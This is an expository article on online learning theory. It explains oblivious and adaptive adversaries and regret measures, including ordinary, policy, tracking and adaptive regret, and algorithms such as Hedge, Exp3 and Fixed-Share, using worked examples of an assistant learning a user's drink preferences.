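# Oblivious and adaptive adversaries in online learning, and the limits they set on learning human preferences

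## Repeated choice, regret, and preferences fixed in advance or chosen in reaction

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies decisions made round after round, where the decision-maker finds out how good a choice was only after making it. "Online" means that the data arrive one piece at a time. Examples include a program that picks an advertisement for each new visitor to a website, and an assistant that must work out what its user wants by offering things and watching what happens. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the subject to Thompson's 1933 work on choosing between treatments in clinical trials and to the study of repeated games that James Hannan and David Blackwell began in the 1950s.

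The theory appeals to people building preference learners because its guarantees hold even when a user's wishes drift or change abruptly. A good deal can be guaranteed if those wishes change independently of the assistant's actions, but some guarantees of the same kind become impossible if the wishes respond to what the assistant has already done.

### The game and how to score it

The standard game has a learner (an algorithm), $K$ actions and $T$ rounds. In each round, an adversary assigns every action a loss between 0 and 1. The learner picks an action, usually by drawing it from a probability distribution, and incurs that action's loss. It then receives some feedback. Some authors use rewards instead of losses, but a reward of $r$ is equivalent to a loss of $1-r$.

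Feedback comes in two standard forms. Under full-information feedback, the learner sees the losses of all $K$ actions. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, give the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time but can see at the end of the day how every stock did. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, since a gambler learns only what the chosen machine paid. Most assistants get something closer to bandit feedback, because a user who turns down one restaurant has not revealed what she would have thought of the other nine.

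To judge the learner, one needs something to compare it with. Comparing it with the best possible sequence of choices is hopeless, as Dani and Hayes (2006), in *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out, because a sequence picked in hindsight can dodge every loss that nobody could have foreseen. The usual remedy is to compare it only with strategies that make a single decision and use it in every round. Write $\ell_t(x)$ for the loss of action $x$ in round $t$ and $x_t$ for the action the learner took. The regret after $T$ rounds is then

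$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(y).$$

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that $R_T/T$ tends to zero. The learner has then learned in the sense that its average loss per round approaches that of someone who knew the best single action from the start. If regret is linear, the average shortfall never goes away. Regret measures loss only relative to the best single action, so if every action is bad, a learner can have zero regret and still serve its user badly.

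The Hedge algorithm achieves sublinear regret. It gives every action a starting weight of 1 and draws an action each round with probability proportional to the weights. After the round, it multiplies each action's weight by $(1-\varepsilon)$ raised to the power of that action's loss, so it draws actions with high losses less often. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that with a suitable $\varepsilon$ the expected regret stays below $2\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{T\ln K}$. For two actions, this bound is about 235 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.024 a round, and it falls to 0.0024 a round over a million rounds. Over six rounds the bound is 5.8 and the largest possible regret is 6, so the bound is almost useless for short interactions.

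No learner can beat this order of growth. If fair coin flips set all the losses, every learner loses half the rounds on average, but the action that turns out best will have lost fewer than half, by an amount of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$. Pseudo-regret is a weaker measure that compares the learner with the action that is best in expectation. In this example it is zero, because all the actions are equally good in expectation. Some theorems bound only pseudo-regret, so a published bound is easy to misread. Bandit feedback also makes the bound larger. For Exp3, which applies a similar weighting scheme to estimated losses, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a pseudo-regret bound of order $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. With a hundred actions, the extra factor of $\sqrt{K}$ makes this bound roughly ten times as large as it would be under full information.

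### Who sets the losses

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use "adversary" for whatever mechanism sets the gains or losses, whether or not it is hostile. Their example is a rigged casino whose owner may fix the payout of every machine in every round. For an investor, the adversary is the stock market. The word marks a worst-case assumption. A guarantee against an adversary holds for every way of setting the losses that the rules allow, and therefore for the actual one. Impossibility results need more careful interpretation because they show only that some permitted adversary makes the learner fail, and a particular person may be nothing like that adversary.

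Adversaries differ in how much of the learner's past they can react to. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) formalize this by letting the loss in round $t$ depend on all the learner's actions up to and including that round. The adversary chooses a sequence of functions $f_1, f_2, \ldots, f_T$ before play, and the learner's loss in round $t$ is $f_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t)$. The adversary can still react to the learner because the functions can specify its reactions in advance. For example, a function can assign action 1 a high loss if the learner also took action 1 in the previous round.

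An oblivious adversary must use functions that ignore the past. For any two histories and any current action $x_t$,

$$f_t(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1},x_t)=f_t(x'_1,\ldots,x'_{t-1},x_t).$$

A memory-bounded adversary may look back over the last $m$ actions and no further. In every round $t>m$ its loss must reduce to some function $g_t$ of those $m$ actions and the current one:

$$f_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t)=g_t(x_{t-m},\ldots,x_t).$$

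An oblivious adversary is the case $m=0$, where $m$ is the number of earlier choices that can affect the current loss, and a fully adaptive adversary is the case where $m$ is unlimited. In many realistic situations, $m$ is small. If an investor pays a commission on each trade, for example, the loss depends on today's stock and yesterday's, so $m=1$. Whether an adversary is oblivious can also depend on the learner's size. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that the market counts as oblivious only while the investor's trades are too small to move prices.

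An adversary that picks its loss sequence at random is still oblivious if it does so before play begins, as in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023). An adaptive adversary can use the results of the learner's earlier random draws, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains, but it must commit to its choice for the current round before seeing the learner's current draw.

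Against an adaptive adversary, regret needs a longer formula. With capital letters for the learner's random actions, it is

$$\max_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_{t-1},y)\right].$$

The comparison substitutes the fixed action $y$ one round at a time and keeps the history produced by the learner's actual choices. Policy regret instead accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to $y$, while tracking regret lets the benchmark change its action a limited number of times.

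### Preferences in the adversary's place

In a preference-learning problem, the human's preference in a given round determines the loss of every possible action, so the sequence of preferences corresponds to the adversary's sequence of loss functions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup to model a human and an assistant who share a reward. In the paper's oblivious setting, nature fixes the preferences $\theta^{(1)},\ldots,\theta^{(T)}$ before the first round, while in its adaptive setting, nature may choose each one after seeing the earlier rounds.

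Oblivious preferences need not be stable ones. The human may want something different every day of the year, provided the assistant's conduct has no part in it. What the oblivious setting rules out is influence, and influence is easy to find in deployed systems. Slivkins mentions a website whose users gradually get used to a new layout and grow dissatisfied with the old one, and a news recommender whose choice of articles alters what its readers like to read. (Moral philosophers use "adaptive preferences" for a different notion, wants that a person has trimmed to the options available, which is close to Bruckner's definition in *In defense of adaptive preferences*.)

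### Tea or coffee, twice

An assistant offers its user tea or coffee once a day for six days. The loss is 1 for offering the wrong drink and 0 for offering the right one. The assistant starts with tea, then each day offers whatever the user wanted the day before. Because there are only two drinks, the user's answer to one offer also reveals the loss of the other, so bandit feedback gives the assistant as much information as full-information feedback. The two kinds of feedback would differ if there were a third drink.

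Suppose the human wrote her wishes on a list before the week began: tea, tea, coffee, tea, coffee, tea. Now suppose instead that the human is contrary, and wants tea on the first day and after that always the drink the assistant did not offer last time.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written list: wish | tea | tea | coffee | tea | coffee | tea | |
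| Written list: offer | tea | tea | tea | coffee | tea | coffee | |
| Written list: loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Contrary human: wish | tea | coffee | coffee | tea | tea | coffee | |
| Contrary human: offer | tea | tea | coffee | coffee | tea | tea | |
| Contrary human: loss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With the written list, the assistant loses four rounds. Because the list is fixed, offering tea every day would have lost only two, so the regret is 2. Hedge would have begun to favor tea, the better choice. With $\varepsilon=0.24$, about the value that Slivkins's formula gives for six rounds, it would offer tea on a seventh day with probability 0.63.

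The contrary human is an adaptive adversary with a memory of one round. From the second day on, her loss function is 1 if $x_t=x_{t-1}$ and 0 otherwise. This is the reverse of the investor's commission, since the loss comes from repeating a choice rather than changing it. The assistant loses three rounds. She wanted tea three times and coffee three times, so serving the same drink every day would also have lost three rounds against those same wishes, and the regret is zero.

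By that measure the assistant did better with her than with the list. But an assistant that alternated between tea and coffee, starting with tea, would have pleased her every day. And offering tea every day would actually have led to five losses, not the three used as the benchmark, because she would have wanted coffee from the second day on.

### Why randomness matters

The assistant in this example follows a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the rule can work out its offers beforehand. Suppose the human's list is coffee, tea, coffee, tea, coffee, tea. The assistant offers tea first and is wrong, switches to coffee and is wrong again, and loses all six rounds. Offering the same drink every time, whether coffee or tea, would have lost only three. The human, or nature, could use the rule to fix this list before the week began, without reacting to any of the offers.

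Slivkins states the general result that, for any deterministic learner with $K$ actions and losses of 0 or 1, some loss table written in advance makes the learner lose all $T$ rounds while the best action loses at most $T/K$. The adversary builds the table by simulating the learner round by round, giving a loss of 1 to the action the learner is about to take and 0 to the others. Each round adds one unit of loss, so the $K$ actions share $T$ units and at least one has no more than $T/K$. The learner's regret is therefore at least $T(1-1/K)$, which is linear in $T$. In some easier games, however, a deterministic learner does well. If the actions are experts making yes-or-no predictions and one of them is never wrong, following the majority of those who have not yet erred leads to at most $\log_2 K$ mistakes, or ten for 1,024 experts.

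An adaptive adversary cannot cause a deterministic learner more regret than an oblivious one can. If the learner takes actions $x_1,\ldots,x_T$ against a given adaptive adversary, an oblivious adversary could fix the losses $\ell_t(x)=f_t(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1},x)$ before play. Against these losses, the learner takes the same first action and gets the same feedback, so it takes the same second action, and so on, ending with the same losses and regret. That is why Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the distinction meaningful only for randomised players, and why *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) can assume that a deterministic learner's guarantees against oblivious adversaries also hold against adaptive ones.

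An adversary that simulates the game in advance can also hurt a randomised learner, if the learner's average behaviour reveals enough about it. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) concerns forecasters whose stated probabilities should match how often the outcomes occur. The adversary simulates the whole game beforehand, using the forecaster's average prediction in place of its randomised one, and then reveals the simulated outcomes one per round whatever the real forecaster does. This adversary is still oblivious, because it uses the forecaster's description but none of its actual random draws.

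An adaptive adversary can also use the learner's past draws. Suppose the assistant tosses one coin before the first day and then alternates drinks, starting with tea on heads and coffee on tails. If the human has written a list of preferences in advance, the assistant loses three of the six rounds on average, whatever the list. But a human who can react learns the whole pattern from the first offer and can want whichever drink the assistant won't offer on each of the remaining five days, which raises the average loss to 5.5. Hedge is less exposed because it draws its action anew each round, and Slivkins proves the bound of $2\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for it against both adaptive and oblivious adversaries.

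The equivalence for deterministic learners depends on defining regret by a comparison that keeps the history as it happened. If we copy the contrary human's six wishes onto a list and run the same assistant against it, the offers, the losses and the regret of zero stay the same. But the list can't respond to a different choice as she would, so offering tea every day gives a total loss of three against the list and five against her. Policy regret takes those responses into account, so it treats the list and the woman as different opponents even when the assistant is deterministic.

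## Choosing what the learner is compared with

A regret bound is useful only if its benchmark is a result the learner could have achieved. Ordinary regret does not meet this condition when preferences react to the learner's choices. For the contrary tea drinker, the benchmark was three lost rounds, but an assistant that offered tea every day would have lost five.

### A benchmark played in secret

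As Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe it, the ordinary regret formula compares the learner with one that secretly plays a different sequence of actions while an adaptive adversary keeps reacting to the original sequence. No learner can do this. The problem disappears against an oblivious adversary, because a sequence of actions leads to the same losses whether or not the adversary sees it.

A learner can therefore reduce its ordinary regret by lowering its own loss or by raising the benchmark's. Arora, Dekel and Tewari remark that an algorithm that does the latter is only "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that a user who gets coffee is in a bad mood the next day and dislikes whatever the assistant offers. An assistant that offers coffee every day loses every round from the second day on. Tea would have lost those rounds too, given her mood, so the regret never exceeds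 1, however long this goes on, even though offering tea from the start might have pleased her every day.

The same failure occurs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the main example in de Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

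The original example has no numbers, but the following losses fit it. The learner loses 0.2 if both cooperate, 0.8 if both defect, nothing if it defects against a cooperator, and 1 if it cooperates against a defector. Over 100 rounds, a learner that always defects loses nothing in the first round and 0.8 in each of the other 99, for a total of 79.2. If it had always cooperated and the opponent's moves had stayed the same, it would have lost 99.2, so its ordinary regret is zero. But if it had actually cooperated throughout, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the learner would have lost only 20.

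An algorithm such as Hedge does badly in this comparison because it works as designed. Against any fixed sequence of opponent moves, defecting incurs 0.2 less loss than cooperating in every round, so Hedge learns to defect. It cannot connect the opponent's defections with its own earlier ones.

### Policy regret and its linear lower bound

Policy regret replaces the secret benchmark with an open one. It compares the learner's expected loss with the loss of taking a single action in every round and facing the reactions that this would have produced:

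$$P_T=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\right]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\ldots,y).$$

The always-defecting learner has a policy regret of $79.2-20=59.2$ over its 100 rounds. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret equals ordinary regret.

Policy regret still compares the learner only with constant actions, so it can understate how much better the learner could have done. The assistant that copied the contrary human's previous wish has a policy regret of $3-5=-2$, although alternating the drinks would have lost nothing. Policy regret is also harder to measure. With full-information feedback, anyone can compute ordinary regret from a record of the losses, but computing policy regret requires knowing how the person would have reacted to offers the assistant didn't make.

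A more serious difficulty is that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with a very simple adversary. Take any learner with at least two actions, and let $y$ be an action that it takes in the first round with probability $p>0$. The adversary sets every loss in the first round to zero. From the second round on, it uses

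$$f_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1=y,\\ 0 & \text{if } x_1\neq y.\end{cases}$$

If the learner plays $y$ first, it incurs a loss in every later round whatever it does; otherwise it incurs none. Its expected loss is therefore $p(T-1)$. (The published proof has $pT$, but there is no loss in the first round.) Playing any other action in every round would have given zero loss, so the policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$, which is linear in $T$. The ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round, so changing the learner's actions without the adversary reacting would not change its loss.

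With two actions, the adversary can choose whichever action the learner is more likely to take first, so $p$ is at least one half. Over 1,000 rounds, the policy regret is at least $0.5\times 999=499.5$. A learner that picks its first action by a fair coin toss loses 999 rounds in half of all runs and none in the other half, while a learner with a fixed first action always loses 999.

The proof depends on a first choice that the learner can't undo. Full-information feedback would not help, because it arrives only after that choice. A better algorithm would not help either, because the proof doesn't use anything the learner does after its first move. Even an adviser with excellent judgment would do no better without prior knowledge of this person. In this example, linear policy regret comes more from missing information at the start than from a defect in how the learner learns.

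Irreversibility had already appeared in an example by de Farias and Megiddo, based on matching pennies. Each player picks heads or tails, and the learner wins if the choices differ. The opponent has a secret string of $s$ heads and tails and plays at random for the first $s$ rounds. If the learner's choices in those rounds match the string, the opponent plays tails from then on, and the learner can win every later round with heads. Otherwise the opponent keeps playing at random. The learner gets only one attempt, and if it guesses, its chance of matching the string is $2^{-s}$, or 1 in 1,024 for a string of ten.

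They avoid the difficulty by assuming a "flexible" opponent. If the learner follows any one of its available strategies for long enough, its average reward must approach a limit that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. This rules out an adversary that punishes the learner forever for its first move. Their algorithm follows one strategy for a whole phase, makes the phases longer each time it returns to that strategy, and judges the strategy only by the rewards it earned. Against tit-for-tat with the losses above, ten rounds of cooperation after a defection give a total loss of 2.8, while ten rounds of defection after cooperation give 7.2. The algorithm can therefore learn that cooperation is better, and if the opponent is flexible, its long-run average reward matches that of the best available strategy.

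Linear policy regret can also arise without an irreversible choice, at least for a particular algorithm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an adversary that runs Exp3's calculations on the learner's past actions and sets each action's loss to the probability that Exp3 would now choose it. When the learner is Exp3, the actions it is more likely to choose have higher losses, so its probabilities drift toward equality, and with $K$ actions it keeps losing about $1/K$ per round. If the learner had taken one action throughout, the simulated Exp3 would have lowered that action's probability, and therefore its loss, toward zero.

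Exp3's regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ holds against adaptive adversaries, but it bounds ordinary regret. The linear lower bound for every learner is on policy regret, so the two results are consistent, as Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir point out. A guarantee that "holds against adaptive adversaries" therefore doesn't establish that the learner does well once the adversary's reactions to its choices are counted. Sublinear policy regret is possible if the adversary's memory is bounded.

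### When the two measures conflict

A learner with low policy regret can still have high ordinary regret, even though policy regret looks like the more demanding measure. Tit-for-tat is an example. With the losses above, each cooperation adds 0.2 to the learner's loss in the same round, and each defection adds 0.8 in the next round. Suppose the learner cooperates in $n$ of the $T$ rounds. Its ordinary regret is $0.2n$, because ordinary regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, and defecting would then have lowered the loss by 0.2 each time. Its policy regret is about $0.6(T-n)$, because each defection lowered the loss by 0.2 and then raised it by 0.8. Since $n$ and $T-n$ add up to $T$, at least one of the two regrets must be linear in $T$.

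*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that there is an adversary with a short memory against which every sequence of actions with sublinear policy regret has linear ordinary regret, and vice versa. The simplest version of this adversary fits a user with a usual drink and an alternative. After two usual drinks in a row, she gets a satisfaction of 1 from the alternative and 1/2 from another usual drink. In every other case she gets 0.

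Consider two assistants that each serve her for 900 days. The figures ignore small effects at the start.

| Assistant's offers | Satisfaction | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual drink every day | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| Usual, usual, alternative, repeated | 300 | 0 | 150 |

The first assistant serves her as well as possible, because each use of the alternative loses more over the following days than it gains on the day itself. It still has large ordinary regret, because in the secret benchmark she gets the alternative every day and her routine is never disturbed. The second assistant does perfectly when measured by ordinary regret, but it leaves her worse off.

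The second row also corrects a detail in the published proof. The three-day cycle has zero ordinary regret and earns $T/3$, whereas the proof assumes that a sequence with sublinear ordinary regret earns almost nothing and so gives its policy regret as about $T/2$. The theorem still holds with the smaller figure of about $T/6$, because the alternative can follow two usual drinks on at most one day in three.

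The conflict need not arise when the other party is also a learner pursuing its own interests. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that if both players use stable algorithms with sublinear ordinary regret, both also have sublinear policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last $m$ moves hardly changes the probabilities it uses to choose its current move. Hedge and Exp3 are both stable, since these changes add up to order $m\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. If a player deviates for $m$ rounds, its opponent therefore behaves nearly as it would have otherwise, so the secret and open benchmarks almost agree.

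This result gives the designer of an assistant only limited assurance. It covers reactions to only the last $m$ moves, and it requires the human to adjust as gradually as such an algorithm does. This excludes tit-for-tat, which completely reverses its next reply after one defection. Low regret on both measures also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. For example, two Hedge players in the prisoner's dilemma both learn to defect, and neither could have restored cooperation with a few cooperative moves.

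### Preferences that change on their own schedule

If the assistant's actions don't affect how preferences change, ordinary and policy regret agree, but both can set too low a standard. Suppose a user wants tea for 500 days and then coffee for 500 days. Serving the same drink every day would be wrong on 500 days, so an assistant can be wrong on 500 days and still have zero regret.

Hedge does almost exactly that. Suppose it multiplies an action's weight by $e^{-0.1}$ after each loss ($\varepsilon \approx 0.095$). By the end of the tea period, the weight of coffee is $e^{-50}$ times that of tea, and the two weights take another 500 days to become equal. Hedge's expected loss over the 1,000 days is about 500.5 and its regret is 0.5, although it serves the wrong drink for nearly the whole second half.

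Tracking regret uses a stricter benchmark. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes it in three steps: split the rounds into segments, pick an action for each segment, and add up the losses. With $S$ segments that begin in rounds $s_1,\ldots,s_S$, where $s_1=1$ and $s_{S+1}=T+1$, and with actions $b_1,\ldots,b_S$, the definition is

$$R_T^{\text{track}}(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\min_{s_2<\cdots<s_S}\;\min_{b_1,\ldots,b_S}\;\sum_{i=1}^{S}\;\sum_{t=s_i}^{s_{i+1}-1}\ell_t(b_i).$$

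Tracking regret with one segment is ordinary regret. With two segments, the benchmark in the tea-then-coffee example has zero loss, so Hedge's tracking regret is 500.5. Tracking regret is also called "shifting regret" or "switching regret".

The learner knows neither where the segments begin nor which action suits each one. It could run Hedge with every possible plan as a separate action, but for two drinks and 1,000 days, there are about 82 billion plans with exactly five segments. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) avoids tracking every plan with an algorithm, now known as Fixed-Share, that keeps only one weight per action.

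Fixed-Share adds one step to Hedge. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) gives a version with a learning rate $\eta$ and a share rate $\alpha$. After seeing the losses of all $K$ actions in a round, the learner updates its probabilities in two steps.

1. As in Hedge, reduce the probability of each action $j$ according to its loss, here by multiplying it by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(j)}$, and rescale so that the results $v_{1,t+1},\ldots,v_{K,t+1}$ add up to 1.
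2. Take a fraction $\alpha$ of the total and share it equally, so that the next probabilities are $p_{j,t+1}=(1-\alpha)v_{j,t+1}+\alpha/K$.

With $\alpha=0$, this is Hedge. The sharing in step 2 keeps every probability at or above $\alpha/K$, so an action that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the probability of coffee settles at about 0.05 during the tea period. After the user's preference changes, coffee becomes as likely as tea in about 24 days instead of 500. Over the 1,000 days, Fixed-Share serves about 80 wrong drinks on average. Most of these occur because it keeps trying the other drink while the user's preference stays the same.

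The regret bound of Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues makes this trade-off explicit. Against any benchmark with $S$ segments, the expected tracking regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}+\frac{S-1}{\eta}\ln\frac{K}{\alpha}+\frac{T-S}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The first two terms are those of Hedge. The third charges for each switch, since the new action may have to climb from a probability as low as $\alpha/K$. The fourth charges for each round in which the benchmark stays put, since sharing takes probability away from a good action. A larger $\alpha$ makes switches cheaper and stability more expensive. The best choice is $\alpha=(S-1)/(T-1)$, the fraction of rounds in which the benchmark switches. With both parameters tuned, the bound becomes

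$$\sqrt{\frac{TS}{2}\left(\ln K+\ln\frac{eT}{S}\right)},$$

which grows roughly as the square root of $T$ times the number of segments. For two actions and 1,000 rounds, it comes to 89 with two segments, 177 with ten and 447 with a hundred.

This tuning requires the designer to know in advance how long the interaction will last and how often the preferences will change. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) removes most of that requirement for the share rate. If the learner uses $\alpha=1/t$ in round $t$, each switch adds about $\ln(T)/\eta$ to the regret bound instead of $\ln(T/k)/\eta$, where $k$ is the number of switches. The difference is small when switches are rare, and the bound holds for every $T$ and $k$. The designer still has to choose a learning rate $\eta$ that suits the problem.

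A designer may care less about the total than about whether the assistant ever does badly for a long stretch. Adaptive regret measures this as the largest ordinary regret over any stretch of at most $\tau$ rounds. ("Adaptive" here refers to how the learner adjusts and is unrelated to adaptive adversaries.) Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues show that a suitably tuned Fixed-Share keeps adaptive regret below $\sqrt{(\tau/2)\ln(eK\tau)}$. For two drinks and stretches of up to 100 days, this bound is about 18 rounds.

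Tracking regret and adaptive regret both keep the realised losses fixed, so they ignore how the adversary would have reacted to different actions. A learner can therefore do well on either measure by making every alternative look bad. Arora, Dekel and Tewari define a form of policy regret that accounts for these reactions and lets the benchmark switch actions a limited number of times. They obtain sublinear bounds for it when the adversary's memory is bounded.

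### How much change is too much

The Fixed-Share bound stops being useful if the number of segments grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With a change every ten rounds, for example, the bound stays at about 0.45 per round however long the interaction lasts. No algorithm can avoid this problem entirely.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin for each of 1,000 days before the first offer, and writes down tea for heads and coffee for tails. As with the earlier coin-flip losses, any assistant that has to guess gets half the days wrong on average. A benchmark that may change every day gets none wrong, so the expected tracking regret is $T/2$, or 500. This is the average over all possible lists, so for every learner there is at least one list on which its expected regret is 500 or more. Tracking regret can therefore grow linearly with $T$ even when the preferences are oblivious.

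Nearly all of that figure comes from the choice of benchmark. On the same coin tosses, always serving the better of the two drinks loses about 487 rounds on average, so the ordinary regret is about 13. Less frequent changes have a similar but smaller effect. If a new toss decides the wish only every tenth day, the assistant must still guess on the first day of each block, and over 100 blocks it loses at least 50 rounds on average. Copying the previous day's wish loses exactly 50 on average. That is a loss of 0.05 per round, and more experience doesn't reduce it.

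Noise within each segment makes the problem harder, because the learner can't identify the better action from a single day. The coin-flip argument for ordinary regret then applies to each segment separately. Each segment of $T/S$ rounds adds regret of at least order $\sqrt{T/S}$, so the $S$ segments together add at least order $\sqrt{TS}$. Fixed-Share's regret therefore has the best possible order of growth, apart from logarithmic factors.

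Frequent changes in preference do far less harm if the person can indicate what she wants before the assistant acts. In the assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human sees her current preference and takes an action, and the assistant responds to that action. The benchmark for assistance regret is a fixed pair of policies, one that turns preferences into human actions and one that turns human actions into responses. On the coin-toss list, a human who points at the drink she wants and an assistant that serves it never lose a round, even though their policies never change. The two have to learn a common code, but they don't have to predict her wishes. Tracking regret matters in this game too, because the human's policy changes while she learns, and the assistant has to keep up.

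All of these measures evaluate each round's outcome against the preference in that round, so they do not settle which preferences should count when the assistant has helped to change them. Research on recommender systems adds benchmarks based on explicit models of how tastes respond to what people see. The choice among the measures defined so far depends on what the designer needs to know.

| Measure | Question it answers | Main limitation |
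|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | Would one fixed action have done better against the preferences that actually occurred? | Ignores how the person would have reacted to that action |
| Policy regret | Would one fixed action have done better, counting the person's reactions to it? | No learner can keep it sublinear against every adaptive adversary |
| Tracking regret | Would a plan with a limited number of changes have done better against the preferences that occurred? | Ignores reactions, and can be linear if changes are frequent |
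| Adaptive regret | Did the learner fall far behind a fixed action during any stretch of a given length? | Ignores reactions |
| Assistance regret | Would a fixed way of signaling and responding have served the pair better? | Holds the sequence of preferences fixed |

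## Checking whether the learner depends on randomness the adversary can see

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary, but ordinary regret is easier to control. Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, note that a learner free to change its action every round can do well against both adaptive and oblivious adversaries, under full-information or bandit feedback. A learner that must switch actions rarely, preserve privacy or use little memory may have to reuse old random draws or rely on a few options, and an adversary that has watched it can exploit this.

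### Why Hedge does as well against an adaptive adversary

In its exponential form, with learning rate $\eta$, Hedge takes action $i$ in round $t$ with probability

$$p_t(i)=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}},\qquad L_{t-1}(i)=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\ell_s(i).$$

The regret bound starts from a fact about these probabilities. Let $W_t$ be the denominator, which is the sum of the weights before round $t$, so that $W_1=K$, and let $\bar\ell_t=\sum_i p_t(i)\ell_t(i)$ be the average loss under $p_t$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, gives

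$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i p_t(i)e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}\le e^{-\eta\bar\ell_t+\eta^2/8}.$$

After $T$ rounds, the sum is still at least the weight of the best action, $e^{-\eta L^\star}$, where $L^\star$ is that action's total loss. Multiplying the ratios together and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\ell_t-L^\star\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

This holds for every sequence of losses, including one that an adversary makes up as it goes along.

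The learner's expected loss in round $t$ is exactly the average loss $\bar\ell_t$, because the adversary must fix $\ell_t$ before it sees that round's draw, and the draw uses fresh randomness. Seeing earlier draws doesn't help the adversary. With full information, $p_t$ depends only on past losses, so even an oblivious adversary that knows the algorithm can compute it. With the best choice of $\eta$, the expected regret against either adversary is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$, which is about 59 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

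A single run can do worse than this by chance. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the actual loss exceeds the sum of the $\bar\ell_t$ by more than $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. In the same example, this adds 152 to the regret bound for $\delta=0.01$, so the regret stays below 211 in at least 99% of runs.

A learner needs fresh random draws as well as the right probabilities. Suppose an assistant computes Hedge's probabilities correctly but draws only one random number $u$ between 0 and 1, before the first day. It serves tea whenever the probability of tea is above $u$, and coffee otherwise. If the list of wishes is written in advance, the assistant serves tea each day with the same probability as Hedge, so its expected regret over 1,000 days is also at most 19.

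A person who reacts to the assistant's offers can narrow down $u$. On the first day she wants coffee. From then on, she wants whichever drink the assistant did not serve on the first day, until the assistant switches drinks. Each day her wish moves the probability of tea one step up or down a fixed series of values, so when the assistant switches, she learns which two values $u$ lies between. She can then predict every later offer and want the other drink. The assistant is right on at most two days, while the better fixed drink is wrong on at most 500, so the regret is at least 498.

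### Bandit feedback and the meaning of a regret bound

Under bandit feedback, Exp3 has to estimate the losses it doesn't see. It divides the loss of the action it took by the probability of taking it, and it counts the other losses as zero:

$$\hat\ell_t(i)=\begin{cases}\ell_t(i)/p_t(i) & \text{if } x_t=i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Given the past, the loss estimate $\hat\ell_t(i)$ has expected value $\ell_t(i)$. Exp3 sets its weights from these estimates, so its probabilities depend on its earlier draws. An adaptive adversary sees those draws and can compute the probabilities, while an oblivious one cannot. Neither can predict the next draw, and Exp3's pseudo-regret bound holds against both.

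Pseudo-regret and expected regret differ in where the maximum stands:

$$\max_y\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(y)\right]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\max_y\sum_t \ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(y)\right].$$

Against a fixed list of losses the two are equal, because the same action is best in every run. Against an adaptive adversary, the best action can depend on the learner's draws. (The regret formula given earlier for adaptive adversaries has the maximum outside the expectation, so it is a pseudo-regret.)

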